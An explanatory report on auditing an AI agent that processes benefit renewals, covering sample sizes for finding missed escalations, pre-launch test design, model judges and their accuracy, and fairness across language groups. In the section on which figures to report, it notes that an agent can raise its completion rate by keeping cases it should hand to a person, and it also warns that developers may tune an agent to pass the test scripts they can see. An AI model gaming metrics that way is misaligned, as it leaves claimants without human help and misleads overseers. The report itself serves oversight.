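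German tax law requires random checks wherever tax offices use software to choose which returns need a closer look. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code calls this software a risk management system. In the English translation, which the research service of the Bundestag (2026) dates to 2017, the system must at least ensure that:

- officials fully examine "a sufficient number of cases", chosen "on the basis of random selection"
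- officials review the cases that the system picks out
- officials "are able to select cases for comprehensive review" themselves
- "regular reviews" determine whether the system is fulfilling its objectives.

The random sample can find problems that the selection rules don't look for. Officials can also choose cases to review based on what they learn in their work. For example, an official who hears that a local employer has started paying part of its wages in vouchers can check its workers' files. The agency should leave these hand-picked cases out of its error rate, because officials choose cases they already suspect.

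The law doesn't define "sufficient", and it forbids publishing details that could endanger lawful taxation. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on these systems, confirms that the technical details are secret, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the samples are large enough. It describes the systems' purpose as preventing tax evasion, but a benefits agency would have to look just as hard for claimants who got too little. The rule predates AI agents, but it doesn't depend on how the software works.

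### How many cases are enough?

Suppose auditors check 300 of the 16,400 completed renewals and find no missed escalations. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). The agency can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but there could still be about 160 missed cases a month. For other sample sizes with no missed escalations, the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked.

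If the auditors find six misses instead, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 120 to 700 cases a month. Finding only three the next month wouldn't show that the agency had halved the problem. A year of samples with no misses would reduce the upper limit to about 0.08%, or 14 cases a month, if the agent and its work had stayed the same.

Checking 300 cases a month at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours on top of the reviewers' ordinary work. Like reviewers, the auditors should start from the original documents and phone some of the claimants, because they will undercount the missed cases if they only reread the files.

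A random sample is particularly poor at finding rare, severe misses. If 16 of the 16,400 claimants were in danger and the agent completed their renewals anyway, 300 random checks would find none of them in about three months out of four. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, auditors would have to check about 2,800 cases, which would take over 930 hours.

The agency therefore needs targeted samples too. It can draw them from cases that nearly set off a trigger, such as messages just below the distress threshold, or from cases with a known risk, such as rent arrears. Suppose 800 completed renewals have one of these signs, and 12 of the 16 people in danger are among them. Checking 300 of the 800 would find four or five of the 12. The other four have no such sign, so only the random sample could find them.

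The agency should estimate missed escalations separately for each group, because pooling the two samples would give the wrong rate. Suppose auditors find 30 missed escalations of any kind in 300 of the 800 targeted cases, and three in 300 random cases from the other 15,600. Scaling up each rate gives 80 misses in the first group (10% of 800) and 156 in the second (1% of 15,600). The estimate is therefore 236 misses a month, or 1.4% of all cases. Pooling the samples would give 33 in 600, or 5.5%, which would mean about 900 misses a month.

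### Testing before launch

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says agencies must test agents against unexpected inputs. One method it describes is a "ground truth" set of test cases with known right answers. For escalation, the right answer is whether the agent should hand over the case and, if so, to whom.

The agency should write test cases that only just set off each trigger and others that only just don't. If the agent must hand over to a person after a second unanswered question, one test script should have one unanswered question and another should have two. For a trigger in ordinary code, a few cases on each side may be enough, because the code gives the same result every time. A trigger that depends on a model needs many more cases, and the agency should run each case several times.

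An agency can test the agent on pairs of files that differ in one fact. For example, in one file, a claimant's payslip explains the gap between her form and the payroll record. In the other, the payslip is missing, so the agent should ask for it and hand over the case if it doesn't arrive. As in the AgentAbstain test, the agent should pass only if it gets both right. The agency also needs pairs that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's name.

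Test messages should express the same need in different words. A claimant with no money for food might write "I can't afford to eat", "bit tight til friday tbh" or a formal paragraph in Polish, or her sister might write for her. People who speak each language should write the test messages in that language, because translations of English scripts will leave out expressions that English speakers don't use.

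Before launch, while staff still decide every renewal, the agency can run a **silent trial** that records what the agent would have done. Staff decide without seeing the agent's choices and note whether each case needed a person. The agency can then count missed and needless escalations in the same cases. For some cases, two officials should judge independently whether a person was needed. If they often disagree, the trigger is probably too vague.

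If 5% of renewals need a person, a trial of 10,000 renewals will include about 500 that do, but perhaps only ten people in danger, so scripts have to cover the rare cases. A silent trial also can't show how claimants respond to the agent's questions. A sensible next step is to let the agent talk to a small group of claimants while staff continue to make every decision.

### Can software mark the tests?

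An agency with thousands of test conversations will want a model to mark them. *SCOPE* makes the marking easier by asking separately whether the customer needed a person and whether the agent handed over. Its rule for customer service is that the agent should hand over when someone has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. The test set has 286 conversations and covers all four possible results almost equally:

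| | Agent handed over | Agent didn't hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Person needed | 74 correct | 69 missed |
| Person not needed | 70 needless | 73 correct |

If each conversation is marked only right or wrong, the agency can't tell whether its escalation triggers are too strict or too loose. In a benefits service, ordinary code can check the case record to see whether the agent handed the case to a person, so a model only has to judge whether the agent should have.

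In the test, the judges had to say whether the agent had acted correctly, and guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers gave some models the whole policy in one prompt. They also used a program that splits the policy into narrower questions and combines the answers in code.

| Model | Whole policy | Split into questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 89% |
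| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 78% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 89% | Not tested |

Splitting the policy helped a lot, although a rival method did slightly better with the two GPT-5.4 models. The judges' answers can also change between runs. On a different task, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in five runs for 37% of items, compared with 5–7% for two open models using the split program. The researchers didn't report this for escalation.

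High accuracy means only that the judge's decisions match the written rule. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks three times for a refund on a blender that never arrived. Her second message adds that the tracking page lists it as signed for. Under the policy, this is new information and not a repeat, so she doesn't yet need a person. An early version of the judge counted the message as a repeat and was marked wrong. An agency might reasonably change the rule to count such messages as repeats.

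A judge that is 95% accurate would still be a bad way to measure the missed-escalation rate. If 1% of the 16,400 completed renewals are misses, it would correctly flag about 156 of them and wrongly flag about 812 other cases, making the rate look like 5.9%. The agency can correct for the false flags if it knows exactly how common they are, but a small error in that figure can make the estimate badly wrong. If it believes the judge wrongly flags 5.5% of sound cases when the real figure is 5%, the corrected rate is about 0.45%, less than half the true rate.

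The same judge would be very useful for choosing a targeted sample. Auditors who read 300 cases it flagged would find about 48 misses, compared with three if they read 300 random cases. A judge tested on a single customer-service rule may do much worse on benefit files, so the agency should first compare its verdicts with those of its own officials.

### Which figures to report together

The Digital Transformation Agency's list of tests includes each agent's success rate for completing tasks. An agent can improve that rate by keeping cases it should hand over. Amy Gleason, who heads the US DOGE Service, said in November 2026 that performance measures should also examine whether a service recognises when to escalate to a human, MeriTalk reports.

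An agency can't tell from a falling escalation rate alone whether the agent is missing cases that need a person. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 renewals need a person each month, and escalations fall from 3,600 to 2,400. The agent may have improved, or one of the triggers may have stopped working.

| | Before | Agent improves | Trigger breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 3,600 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
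| Needless | 2,750 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Missed | 150 | 100 | 400 |

Either way, reviewers would have a shorter queue with fewer needless cases. The agency would find the extra 250 or 300 missed cases only by checking completed cases.

The agency should publish both missed and needless escalations for each trigger. Escalating a case that the law reserves for a person is never needless, even when the official agrees with the agent. The agency should also report how long people wait, including those whose cases are still open, because an average of closed cases leaves out the longest waits. The share of outcomes that reviewers change is useful too, but ambiguous. If reviewers change only 2%, the agent may have handled the escalated cases correctly, or the reviewers may be approving everything without reading it.

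### Differences between groups

Letting software decline uncertain cases can improve accuracy overall without helping every group. The idea goes back at least to Chow's "reject option" of 1970, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026). *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) summarizes later research that found the method can widen gaps in accuracy between groups, and even reduce accuracy for the group that was already worst off.

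Suppose the agent handles 1,000 renewals in English and 1,000 in another language, and hands a person the 100 in each group that it is least certain about.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before any escalation | 50 (5%) | 80 (8%) |
| Mistakes among the 100 escalated | 40 | 40 |
| Mistakes left among the other 900 | 10 (1.1%) | 40 (4.4%) |

Both groups are better off, but the error rate in the second language has risen from 1.6 times the English rate to four times. The agent is confident about more of its mistakes in that language, so the threshold doesn't catch them.

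Later researchers designed methods that balance abstention across groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* argues that fairness checks usually cover only broad groups and can overlook smaller ones within them. Its method uses evidence from the broader groups that a small group belongs to, and declines to predict only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer. This research covers prediction software rather than agents that work through a case, but an agent with a confidence threshold could have the same problem.

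The agency has to compare missed cases, needless escalations and waiting times across groups, because escalating an equal share of each group won't necessarily help, as the table shows. It needs enough cases from each group to make that comparison. If 2% of claimants write in Somali, a random sample of 300 will contain about six. The agency should draw a separate sample for such a group and, where numbers allow, for combinations such as older people who write in Somali.

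### What should force a new test?

Test results apply only to the system that the agency tested. The Digital Transformation Agency calls for periodic review and re-validation of agents, and its monitoring criteria suggest watching for changes in an agent's constraints and authorisations. An agency could decide in advance which changes require which tests:

| What changes | Example | What to test again |
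|---|---|---|
| Law | "Must" becomes "may" | The fixed triggers and every script involving that provision |
| Model or instructions | The supplier replaces the model | All scripts in every language, and calibration |
| Data | A payroll feed adds a new type of income | Triggers that use the feed, on recent cases |
| Process | A check moves from the start to the end | The whole process, in a new pilot |

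HMRC changed its process when it removed the payroll check after its child benefit pilot, and the outdated Australian system went wrong after the law changed. In both cases, the software could have passed its old tests, because they were written for the old process or the old law.

After any of these changes, the agency should restart its count of clean samples and check more cases for the first few weeks. Suppliers can change a model without announcing it, so the agency should also run a small, fixed set of scripts every day and investigate if the results shift.

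Auditors should turn every missed escalation they find into a new script. Developers will adjust the agent until it passes the scripts they can see, so the agency should keep some hidden and replace any that leak.
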